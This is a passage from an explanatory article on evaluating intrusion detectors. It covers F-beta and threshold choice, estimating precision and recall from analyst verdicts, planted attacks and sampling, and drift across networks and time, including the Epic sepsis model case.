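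The weight on recall depends on how many alerts the detector raises. For the login detector it is 20/136, or 15%. It is 38% at the strict threshold from earlier, which produces 32 alerts, and 2% at the loose one, which produces 918. But recall doesn't matter more to the analyst just because a detector raises fewer alerts. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should come from the problem and the user. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) likewise describes the weight in the general formula as one to set from external considerations.

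One reply is that this weight only appears when F1 is rewritten as an ordinary average. In the original harmonic form, beta fixes the weights on the two reciprocals, so they are the same for every detector. Christen and colleagues still prefer the ordinary average and suggest using equal weights by convention, but on that average, flagging every session beats the login detector. Piérard and colleagues tested scores against a set of axioms for sensible rankings, and every F-beta passed while the arithmetic and geometric means failed. The objection does show that "F1 treats precision and recall equally" is too simple, but the equal-weight average is worse than F1 for rare events.

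Hand and Christen's other remedy, which is better suited to a SOC, is to have every method flag the same number of items. They show that F1 comparisons are then fair, because the weights on precision and recall are the same for every method. Suppose two detectors each use a budget of 100 alerts a day, and one catches 15 of the 20 malicious sessions while the other catches 12. The first has higher recall (75% against 60%), higher precision (15% against 12%) and a higher F1 (0.25 against 0.20). With the number of alerts fixed, all three measures must rank the detectors in the same order. An engineer can therefore report recall at the budget, which is easier to understand than F1 and reflects the team's capacity.

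### Choosing a threshold

Engineers also use F-beta to set a detector's threshold, by trying different values on labelled data and keeping the one with the highest F-beta. In an artificial example in *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), adjusting the threshold raised the best F1 of any classifier from 58.0% at its default threshold to 67.5%, the highest possible on that data. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that this method works with any score that ranks events correctly by their probability of being malicious, even if the score isn't itself a probability.

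If the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, about 30% of events scored at 30% are malicious. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the threshold that maximizes F1 is then half the highest F1 the detector can reach. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of alerts and malicious events. Flagging one more event adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the event's probability of being malicious to the numerator. The extra alert therefore raises F1 only if that probability is more than half the current F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) confirms the result with calculus.

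For general beta, the same reasoning gives a threshold of F-beta / (1 + beta²). Suppose no setting of the login detector beats the strict one on F1 (0.46) or F2 (0.54). To maximise F1, the detector should flag sessions with at least a 23% chance of being malicious, and to maximise F2, those with at least an 11% chance.

Oddly, the rule can flag an event in one batch but not in another. Lipton and colleagues describe an event with a 10% probability of being positive. If it has the highest probability in its batch, maximising F1 means flagging it. If the same event is among a large number of others at 50%, the best F1 rises to about 0.67, so the threshold rises to 33% and the event isn't flagged. An engineer who thinks a 10% chance of an intrusion is worth investigating would presumably think so regardless of the other events in the batch.

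Maximising F1 also gives a weaker detector a lower threshold. In the extreme case, a detector that can't tell attacks from benign events at all maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and chose thresholds to maximise the average F1 across terms. The model had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, and it assigned several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The average still looked good because the model did well on other terms. Engineers who average F1 over many types of attack could get the same result, with false alerts for one poorly detected type filling the queue.

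A threshold may also have the highest F1 on labelled data by luck. Lipton and colleagues simulated a detector that assigned random scores, using a million events per run and 10,000 runs for each base rate. Flagging everything always gave the best F1 in the long run. But when positives were rare, the threshold with the highest F1 in the sample usually flagged only a small fraction of events, because a few positives had landed near the top of the ranking by chance and inflated F1 there.

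In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) avoid this kind of tuning. They set each threshold at the highest score that any benign event reached in a separate validation period, and don't use the test data until the end.

### Comparing costs directly

An F-beta threshold depends on how well the detector performs. If an engineer knows what each kind of mistake costs, the threshold should depend only on those costs. Suppose a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alerts. Flagging a session is then worthwhile whenever its chance of being malicious is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Expected cost is the average cost of a detector's mistakes, and for the three settings of the login detector it looks like this, counted in false alerts per day:

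| Setting | False alerts | Missed attacks | F1 | F2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 820 |
| As in the example | 100 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 500 |
| Loose | 900 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1,100 |

The strict setting scores highest on both F1 and F2, yet it costs 64% more than the middle one. A formula from Piérard and colleagues gives the beta at which two settings tie. The middle setting scores higher than the strict one only when beta is above about 3.3, and the loose setting scores higher than the middle one only when beta is above about 18. An engineer who picked F2 out of concern about missed attacks would be using much too small a beta, and could find that out only by working out the costs.

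Someone has to estimate how much harm each kind of error does, which is difficult. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very hard to say how much worse it is to miss a disease than to misdiagnose a healthy person, and that people struggle with such comparisons even in finance, where everything is measured in money. Estimating what an intrusion would have cost if it had happened is probably no easier.

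But a rough answer is often enough. Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds 80 false alerts and catches four more attacks, or 20 false alerts for each extra attack caught. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 400 for each extra attack caught. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if a missed attack is as bad as between 20 and 400 false alerts. A manager who couldn't defend the number 100 might be quite sure that the right number is in that range.

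### Who can use the score

F-beta is most useful to an engineer comparing versions of a detector on the same data. The engineer hardly needs it if precision and recall both improve, since every F-beta then rises, but it can help when one improves and the other gets worse. Suppose an update to the login detector reduces false alerts from 100 to 60 a day but catches 15 attacks instead of 16. F1 rises from 0.24 to 0.32 and F2 from 0.41 to 0.48, so the update looks better on both scores. But if missing an attack is as bad as 100 false alerts, the update is a mistake, because the daily harm rises from the equivalent of 500 false alerts to 560. The engineer would do better to tell the manager that the update saves 40 false alerts a day and misses one more attack.

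Software that searches hundreds of settings needs a single number to maximise. Christen and colleagues warn that F1 can be dangerous here, because very different detectors can get the same score. Recall at a fixed alert budget is safer for a SOC, and expected cost is better still if someone can estimate the costs.

Papers on intrusion detectors increasingly report several measures together. Guerra and colleagues, for instance, use the Matthews coefficient, average precision, and a measure that credits a detector for raising at least one correct alert per attack. They found that detectors could score well on that last measure without giving analysts enough information to trace what the attacker did.

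The main danger for an analyst is reading an F-beta score as a probability. Only 14% of the login detector's alerts are true, but its F2 of 0.41 could be misread as 41%. Christen and colleagues note that precision and recall each estimate a probability, while their harmonic mean does not estimate anything about the detector. They also cite Powers's criticism that averaging F1 scores across datasets is meaningless for the same reason.

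*An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) defines F-star, a version of the F-measure that does have a plain meaning. F-star is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and it always ranks detectors in the same order as F1. For the login detector it is 16/120, which means that of all sessions that were malicious or flagged, 13.3% were both. But the denominator includes the four attacks that never raised an alert. An analyst reading an alert already knows that the detector flagged the session, so the relevant proportion is still precision, 16 out of 116.

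## How are precision and recall measured once a detector is in use?

The table for the login detector listed every malicious session, including the four that raised no alert. A security team never has such a table for its own network. It has verdicts on some of its alerts, which are enough to estimate precision. It knows almost nothing about the events that raised no alert, so it can't calculate recall.

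### Precision from customers' verdicts

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports how customers graded alerts from the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, a system built on a large language model. The agent re-examines incidents that Microsoft's security products have already flagged. It assembles a timeline of activity around each incident, looks for evidence for and against possible explanations, and raises a new alert if it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts don't cover. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these new alerts. They marked 871 as true and 217 as false, for a precision of 80.1%.

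| Attack phase | True | False | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 86 | 32 | 72.9% | 64.1–80.2% |
| Execution | 159 | 38 | 80.7% | 74.6–85.7% |
| Post-compromise | 626 | 147 | 81.0% | 78.1–83.6% |
| All | 871 | 217 | 80.1% | 77.6–82.3% |

This is far higher than the login detector's 13.8%, but the agent only examines incidents that already look serious. Its base rate must therefore be much higher than the base rate among ordinary logins, which makes high precision easier to reach. Precision was lowest for initial access, where evidence is often scarce and an attacker's first login can look like an unusual but legitimate one.

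The customers graded each of the agent's alerts individually. Freitas and Gharib did not use verdicts on whole incidents, because an incident can be real if its other alerts are right, even when the agent's alert is wrong.

### What the interval leaves out

The last column of the table gives Wilson intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved the result. Suppose the agent's long-run precision is p. In a sample of n alerts, the observed share of true ones will typically differ from p by about one standard error, √(p × (1 − p) / n). The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share:

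|observed − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(observed + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(observed × (1 − observed)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

For 871 true alerts out of 1,088, the interval runs from 77.6% to 82.3%. For the login detector, one day's 16 true alerts out of 116 give an interval of 8.7% to 21.2%. A month of alerts at the same rate would narrow it to between 12.7% and 15.0%.

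A simpler textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed share instead of from p, and it is unreliable in small samples. If all five alerts in a sample are true, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%.

Both formulas assume that the verdicts are independent, but one administrator's script might set off five alerts, and a customer who marks all five as false has made only one judgement. In the extreme case, if each organisation gave the same verdict on all its alerts, the 1,088 grades would carry about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 74–85%. No small group of customers dominates the sample, though, since the ten organisations that graded the most alerts supplied 23% of the grades.

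A bigger problem is that the customers chose which alerts to grade. Freitas and Gharib describe the feedback as sparse and unevenly distributed but don't give the total number of alerts. They calculated costs across 90,000 investigations, and about 15% of investigated incidents produced an alert, which suggests a rough minimum of 13,500 alerts. If those investigations cover the same period and regions as the grades, customers graded at most 8% of the alerts.

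The Wilson interval assumes that the ungraded 92% of alerts are like the graded ones, but they might not be. Customers may be more likely to respond when an alert exposes a real attack, or when a false one annoys them. If only half of the ungraded alerts were true, overall precision would be about 52%. With no assumption about the ungraded alerts, it could be anywhere from 6% to 98%. Collecting more grades in the same way would narrow the interval but would not remove this bias.

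A small random sample is better evidence than a large voluntary one. If Microsoft drew 400 alerts at random and had somebody check every one, the confidence interval for precision would be about 8 percentage points wide, and it would apply to all the alerts. Microsoft's experts reviewed a stratified sample of 1,764 alerts, but they judged whether each alert added something new to its incident, such as an attack stage or a compromised account missing from the existing alerts.

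### What counts as a true alert

Even if a team checks every alert, the precision it measures depends on the rule it uses to label them. The shares that Yang and colleagues reported for their centre, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, cover only 14.4 million of the 115 million alerts, those from December 2020 to July 2022. By then the centre was automatically blocking obvious attackers, and the researchers used the blocking records to identify failed attacks.

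| Alerts that count as true | Number | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Successful and failed attacks | 3,949,759 | 27.4% |
| Successful and failed attacks, and benign triggers | 11,006,771 | 76.3% |

The paper rounds the first figure to 0.01%. An analyst looking for a break-in needs the first definition, a team that blocks hostile addresses needs the second, and an engineer checking that the rules match what they should might use the third. The third definition is lenient, though, because the benign triggers include 2.5 million notices about logging failures.

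The researchers could not explain the remaining 23.7% of alerts. If all of these came from failed attacks, the second figure would be 51%. They also found mistakes in the records. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system and hadn't documented.

The 0.008% figure is much less certain than the total of 14.4 million alerts suggests, because the 1,114 alerts behind it came from only three attacks. One compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of them, mostly because the intruder used it to try logging in to other machines. Without that attack, the share would be 13 alerts in 14.4 million, or about one in 1.1 million. A Wilson interval calculated from the alert counts would run from 0.0073% to 0.0082%, which is far too narrow for a figure based on three attacks.

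Analysts also disagree about what to call a false positive. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from an analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". That figure was the analyst's impression rather than a measurement, and survey answers varied widely. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

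Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of these "false positives" are benign triggers. An outdated version of Java, for instance, sets off a correct alert, but many companies knowingly keep old versions because other software depends on them. The researchers think this may explain why SOC staff in an earlier interview study did not regard false positives as a major problem. They argue that grouping benign triggers with false alarms makes a working detector look broken.

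Benign triggers and false alarms can be hard to separate. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, and a rule that matched those words fired every time the customer sold one. The alert was a benign trigger because the rule matched the words it was written to match. But the rule's author wanted to catch attacks on databases, and by that standard the alert was a false alarm.

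Benign triggers and false alarms both count against precision, but separate counts help the engineer because a false alarm calls for a better rule, while a benign trigger may only need an exception for one machine or customer. If a track record gives the number of successful attacks, failed attacks, benign triggers and false alarms, readers can calculate whichever precision they need.

### How reliable are the verdicts?

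An analyst's verdict can also be wrong. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 full-time analysts to decide whether the alarms in six cases from their own SOC were true or false, and to explain why in their own words. The cases included a routine vulnerability scan, an unstable wireless connection and an infected file that antivirus software had quarantined. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

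The researchers chose cases to vary in difficulty, so analysts may well do better on an ordinary day's alerts. But the weak explanations suggest that detailed labels may be unreliable. An analyst who doesn't know what caused an alert can still dismiss it correctly, but can't reliably tell whether it was a benign trigger or a false alarm.

When most alerts are false, even fairly accurate verdicts can badly distort measured precision. Suppose analysts correctly label 83% of the login detector's true alerts and 83% of its false ones. They would recognise 13 of the 16 true alerts but also mark 17 of the 100 false ones as true. Measured precision would be 26%, nearly twice the real 14%.

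If a team knows how often its analysts make each mistake, it can correct for them:

real precision = (measured precision − w) / (r − w)

Here r is the share of true alerts that analysts label true, and w is the share of false alerts that they wrongly label true. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to security incidents, second-tier analysts detect roughly 85–90% of true alerts and reject roughly 70–80% of false ones. At the midpoints of these ranges, the login detector's 13.8% precision would appear as 34%.

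The formula can turn 34% back into 13.8%, but only if the error rates are right. If r stays at 87.5%, the corrected precision falls to 6% when w is 30% instead of 25%, and rises to 20% when w is 20%. To make the correction useful, a team would have to measure its analysts' error rates quite precisely, for example by having senior colleagues recheck a random sample of closed and escalated alerts.

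Rechecking closed alerts is especially important because in the usual workflow they may get no second look, whereas colleagues who investigate an escalated alert will often discover if it is false. The mistakes left in the records therefore tend to be true alerts marked as false, which make precision look lower than it is.

Analysts' incentives affect verdicts too. In interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, staff at companies that monitor other organisations' networks said they felt pressure to report anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick decisions. Analysts may also lack the facts they need. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Displaying a precision figure beside an alert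 might also sway verdicts towards matching that figure.

Verdicts on the same alert can differ without any of them being wrong. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes an AI triage system tested on alerts from a large company's SOC, with the analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate as labels. The paper points out that two analysts may legitimately treat the same alert differently, depending on the context and how much risk they accept. The right decision can also change over time. An alert about a hostile address may deserve escalation at first but be safe to dismiss once the firewall blocks that address. Precision calculated from such labels is the share of alerts that analysts thought worth escalating, which is useful for planning work but is not the share that came from attacks.

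### Recall from attacks that came to light

Some missed attacks are discovered later, when a user notices something odd or an outside organisation contacts the team. The team can count how many of the attacks in its incident reports had raised an alert. Yang and colleagues had reports on 11 successful attacks from the period covered by their alerts. The SOC had detected seven through network alerts, although the alerts for two of those seven were missing from the logs. Account owners or other users discovered two more, and other parties, such as a mailing list for network administrators, reported the last two.

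Seven out of 11 is a recall of 64%, with a Wilson interval of 35% to 85%. The incident reports are more informative than the percentage because they show which attacks the alerts missed. The alerts mostly caught intruders whose activity on the network was conspicuous after they broke in, such as scanning other machines. They missed intruders who used a stolen account to take a few credentials or meeting notes, or to send a few phishing emails. After missing an intruder who used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, the team wrote new rules, and an alert later caught someone else doing the same.

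The interval accounts for the small number of attacks, but not for attacks that nobody discovered. Those are more likely to have raised no alert, so 64% is probably too high. If there were 11 undiscovered attacks and none of them raised an alert, recall would be 7 out of 22, or 32%.

Incident reports also overstate recall if the network monitor's own detections lead to the reports. A SOC that relied entirely on one detector and never heard from users would know only about the attacks that detector caught, so its measured recall would be 100%.

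### Planted attacks

A team can stage attacks itself instead of depending on chance discoveries. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this, based on an idea from the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, where scientists inject artificial signals to test the system. The tool combines recordings of network traffic from different stages of an attack, changes the addresses to suit the organisation's network, and inserts the result into live or recorded traffic. The analysts don't know what kind of attack to expect or when. Afterwards, the tool compares their reports with the attacks it inserted.

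The researchers tried the method on 124 master's students, who worked mostly in pairs with a real university SOC's equipment and recorded traffic. The researchers inserted two attacks. One imitated the Mirai botnet and raised several high-priority alerts, while the other exploited a mail server and raised only one. Some groups used the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules. The disabled rules were irrelevant to the two attacks and mostly covered policy violations, such as the use of chat software.

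Of the groups with the default rules, 57% reported at least one planted attack, compared with 71% of those with the shorter list. The difference was clearest for the mail-server attack, where the odds of a report were about three times as high with the shorter list. There was no noticeable difference for the noisier Mirai attack.

Both attacks raised alerts under both sets of rules, so the detector's recall, counted by attack, was 100%. The groups that reported neither attack had the alerts they needed to find them. Planted attacks can therefore measure both whether the detector raises an alert and whether the people reading the alerts recognise the attack. The second measure is closer to what a manager cares about, and removing irrelevant alerts can improve it without changing the detector's ability to spot attacks.

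The percentages probably don't apply to professional analysts. The participants were students with about half an hour of training. They also knew there would be at least one attack and earned credit for finding it, so they had more reason to keep looking than an analyst on a quiet shift.

Planted attacks have the same limits as the simulated intrusions in the Dropbox data. Recall covers only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant, and precision means little. Most of the students' reports were about other events in the background traffic, and some of those could in principle have been real attacks. The researchers had found no sign of real attacks in the recording but couldn't guarantee that there were none.

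### Withheld alerts

Another way to create known misses is to hide alerts about a real attack and see whether a detector can find the activity without them. Freitas and Gharib did this with ten complex incidents, such as ransomware attacks. For each incident, they hid every alert from one phase of the attack (3.4 on average) and left about ten from the other phases visible. The detector, an AI agent running on OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.4, then searched the raw records for what was missing, and Microsoft's experts compared its alerts with the hidden ones. The researchers repeated the test three times.

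In the offline test, GPT-5.4 averaged 97% precision and 66% recall over the three phases. This recall and the 80.1% precision from customers can't be combined into one track record for the agent, because it was running on the older GPT-4.1 when customers graded it. The only offline result given for GPT-4.1 is an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4. An F1 of 0.65 would correspond to a recall of roughly 49% if precision were 97%, or 55% if precision were 80%.

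The tasks also differed, because every incident in the offline test was a real attack with something hidden, while in daily use the agent also examines incidents with nothing left to find. That alone would raise precision in the test. Microsoft's experts graded the results in the offline test, while customers graded them in daily use.

Recall in the offline test is the share of hidden activity that the agent recovered. Microsoft's other detectors had originally caught all of that activity, so the test excluded attacks that no Microsoft product has detected. Those attacks may well be harder to find. The test suits an agent whose job is to fill gaps in known incidents, but it can't show how many attacks an organisation is missing.

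### Checking events that raised no alert

The most direct way to find misses is to pick unflagged events at random and investigate them. Suppose the login team checks 1,000 of the 999,884 sessions that raised no alert in a day and finds nothing malicious. This is very weak evidence that the detector missed few malicious sessions.

If a share q of unflagged sessions is malicious, the chance that a sample of n unflagged sessions contains no malicious ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a team that finds nothing can be 95% confident only that the share is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 1,000 sessions, the limit is 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed sessions a day. The detector caught 16, so its recall could be as low as 16 out of 3,016, or 0.5%.

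To show by this method that recall is at least 50%, the team would have to rule out more than 16 misses a day. It would need to check nearly 190,000 sessions over several weeks and find no malicious ones. If the detector missed four malicious sessions a day, a sample of that size would contain at least one of them about half the time, and the team would then need a larger sample.

The same rule applies to planted attacks, where it is much less demanding because every trial involves an attack. If a detector catches 60 out of 60 planted attacks, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind.

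Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a general formula for the problem. If a team labels N random events, flagged or not, the variance of its recall estimate is approximately

recall × (1 − recall) / (N × base rate)

In a sample of N events, the team can expect N × base rate to be malicious, and only those help it estimate recall. To measure the login detector's 80% recall with a standard error of 5 points, the team needs 64 malicious sessions. At a base rate of 20 in a million, it would have to label 3.2 million sessions to expect that many. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, this would take one person about 130 years.

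Mistakes by the checkers make the recall estimate worse. If they wrongly judge one harmless session in 1,000 to be malicious, they will find an average of one "miss" in every sample of 1,000. Scaled up to a full day, that is 1,000 missed sessions, and estimated recall falls to 1.6%.

### Choosing a better sample

A team can do better by sampling more heavily from the events most likely to be misses, then correcting for the uneven selection. Suppose the login detector misses 120 malicious sessions in a month, and 90 of them are among the 300,000 sessions that scored just below the threshold. If the team checks 10,000 of those at random, it can expect to find three malicious ones. Each session in the group had a one-in-30 chance of selection, so each malicious one found counts as 30, giving an estimate of 90 misses in the group. A random sample of 10,000 from all the unflagged sessions would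 probably contain none.

Marchant and Rubinstein developed a version of this method that adjusts as it goes. It starts from the detector's scores. People label a batch of events, and the method uses those labels to update its estimate of which events are likely to be positive and to choose the next batch. Each label gets a weight equal to the event's natural chance of selection divided by the chance the method gave it.

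They tested the method on seven datasets, using it to estimate F1 from 2,000 labels and repeating each test 1,000 times. It was best or tied for best on six. In one task, matching records from two sources, only about one pair in 1,000 was a true match, and the average squared error of random sampling was at least ten times that of the weighted methods. Random sampling was competitive when positives were common. Even the rarest positives in these tests, at about one in 3,400, were much more common than the malicious logins in the example, at one in 50,000.

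Weighted sampling works well only if the detector gives fairly high scores to the attacks it misses. In the example, the other 30 misses are scattered among 29.7 million low-scoring sessions. If the team checks 1,000 of these and finds no attacks, the rule of three still allows up to about 89,000 misses. If it finds one, that session will count as 29,700 misses. The method is least informative about the misses that matter most, attacks unlike anything the detector can recognise, because they would be in this low-scoring group.

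Sampling is far more practical for alerts that triage has closed, because attacks are much more common among alerts than among raw events. If a team closes 10,000 alerts and a check of 300 random ones finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 100 wrongly closed alerts. Chen and colleagues build this kind of check into their triage system. If the check finds even one alert that the system should have escalated, the system retrains on recent decisions.

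Their results also show why a recall figure needs its sample size. They tested their system on later alerts that it had not learned from, and for three of the four alert types it escalated everything the analysts had escalated. That was 66 alerts for one of the three types but only five for another, and five out of five is compatible with a recall as low as 57%.

An engineer choosing between two detectors can compare their recall without knowing how many attacks they missed, as long as both run on the same traffic. The total number of attacks is then the same for both and cancels out of the ratio. Suppose the login detector catches 16 malicious sessions and a rival catches 12. The login detector's recall is a third higher, whether there were 20 malicious sessions or 2,000. The engineer can also find some of the login detector's misses among the rival's alerts. If the login detector did not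 flag three of the rival's 12 sessions, there were at least 19 malicious sessions, and the login detector's recall is at most 84%.

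## Does a past record still hold on a new network or a year later?

A track record describes one version of a detector on one network over one period. Anyone who uses it to judge a new alert assumes that conditions are still roughly the same. Drift is change over time that makes past figures less applicable. Moving a detector to another network can bring the same kinds of change all at once.

### Four changes and the figures they affect

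Attacks can become more or less common, ordinary activity can change, attackers can adapt, and engineers can update the detector or move its threshold. Each could change the login detector's daily figures as follows:

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 100 | 13.8% | 80% | 0.01% |
| Attacks become ten times rarer | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% | 80% | 0.01% |
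| A new remote-access tool doubles the false alerts | 16 | 200 | 7.4% | 80% | 0.02% |
| Attackers learn to avoid half of the detections | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 40% | 0.01% |
| An engineer switches to the loose threshold | 18 | 900 | 2.0% | 90% | 0.09% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, precision falls from 14% to under 2% and F1 falls with it, but recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

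A change in benign activity affects the false positive rate and therefore precision. Recall stays the same only if the threshold does. If benign activity triggers more alerts, a detector with a daily alert budget, like Hopper, would raise its threshold to stay within the budget, so recall might fall too.

When attackers adapt, recall falls, and precision falls too because there are fewer true alerts among the same number of false ones. The team may not notice the drop in recall, because the alerts look the same as they would if there were fewer attacks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of 20 attacks a day and raises 100 false alerts. If attackers adapt and recall falls to 40%, the detector raises 8 true alerts and 100 false ones a day. It would raise the same numbers if recall stayed at 80% and attacks became half as common.

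An update can move every figure in either direction, so figures from before it don't describe the new version.

### How much results differ between test networks

Published figures for the same security detector on both a benchmark and a live network are hard to find. Comparisons between benchmarks are the next best evidence, and they show large differences in performance even when researchers train the detector separately for each network.

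Guerra and colleagues studied provenance-based detectors, which represent a computer's activity as a graph of processes, files and network connections and look for unusual parts of it. They used four sets of recordings from one DARPA exercise, covering different machines, operating systems and attacks. They kept the final period of each recording for testing and ran the learned detectors five times with different random starting points. Mean precision, counted by process, was:

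| Detector | Cadets | FiveDirections | Trace | Theia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velox | 88% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Orthrus | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theseus | 0% | 0% | 7% | 61% |
| Allowlist | 43% | 0.3% | 6% | 18% |

Velox appears to work very well on Cadets but not at all on Trace, while Theseus, the researchers' own model, fails on Cadets but does well on Theia. The zero scores are partly due to a strict threshold that let very few alerts through. A simple allowlist, which flags any program whose name or location was not in the training data, had the highest F1 on all four datasets. However, it would miss an attacker who used programs already on the machine.

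Differences in the logs may explain some of the variation. Theia has values for 87% of the descriptive fields the detectors could use, such as program paths and command lines, compared with 24% for Cadets. FiveDirections has a command line for only about 3% of processes, so a detector that relies on command lines has little data to use there, even if it did well elsewhere. But the workloads and attacks also differed, and the researchers could not isolate the effect of the missing fields.

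The threshold chosen beforehand also worked poorly on Theia, where Theseus had an F1 of 0.25. Lowering the threshold by 40% would have raised F1 to 0.62. Guerra and colleagues could find this out only because they had labels for the test period, and a team installing a detector on a new network has no such labels.

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on logs from the same DARPA exercise, a later one and a smaller simulated dataset. Each model received the events recorded during an attack and for an equal length of time before and after it. The model picked out the most suspicious events, software added the processes, files and connections linked to them, and the model then tried to reconstruct the attack.

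Mean precision across the models fell between the earlier exercise and the later one, from 83.9% to 23.7% on Cadets and from 78.1% to 7.1% on Theia. The mean false positive rate for the whole exercise rose 16-fold, from 0.008% to 0.128%. The paper also gives overall precision as 89.3% and 61.4%, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with the results for Cadets and Theia. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to noisier logs and more ambiguous attacks, so both benign activity and attacker behaviour had changed.

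A dataset could have very few malicious events and still be easy. In the earlier exercise's Trace data, only about 0.004% of events were malicious, yet mean precision was 100% because the attacks were easy to tell apart from everything else.

Precision on a live network would probably be lower than any of these figures. In this test, an attack always occupies the middle third of the period a model sees. Most hours on a real network contain no attack, and every alert in those hours is false.

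### Testing in time order

Test results can also be too good because researchers ignore the order of events. They often shuffle several years of data, train the detector on one part and test it on the rest. The detector then learns from some examples that are more recent than the events it is tested on, which could not happen in real use.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It tested Drebin, the detector that partly learned to recognise app stores, and MaMaDroid, which analyses how the functions in an app call one another. When the training and test sets both mixed apps from all three years, F1 was 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, F1 fell to 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid.

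The main reason is that malware comes in families of closely related variants. Shuffling is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training data, while a detector in use also has to classify new families. Another common shortcut is to collect malware and benign apps from different years. A detector can then separate them by age, for instance by checking for programming functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

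An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline. When 90% of the apps in both the training and test data were malware, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.97 with the data shuffled and 0.96 with it in time order. Flagging every app would have scored 0.95, so the small drop doesn't show that the detector holds up over time.

In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with 259,230 apps up to 2018 and examined more closely a deep-learning detector from the original paper that uses the same information as Drebin. Performance again fell by up to 50% under realistic conditions, and the detectors needed regular retraining and re-tuning to stay stable. Drift was less pronounced for malicious Windows programs and PDF files. How long a past record stays reliable therefore depends on what the detector is looking for.

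In their review of common mistakes in security research, Arp and colleagues treat training on future data as a form of "data snooping", the use of information that would not be available in practice. Guerra and colleagues avoided this mistake, but even a careful test in time order covers only the changes that occur in its data. For Theia, they used only the final stretch of the recording because the settings of the program that simulated ordinary users had changed earlier, but a security team can't leave out the weeks in which its users changed their habits.

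### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have an unusually well-documented case of a detector that did worse in use than its developer reported. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

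Epic reported a ROC area of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found a ROC area of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, so its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. Flagging patients at random would have given a precision of 6.6%, so a patient with an alert was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

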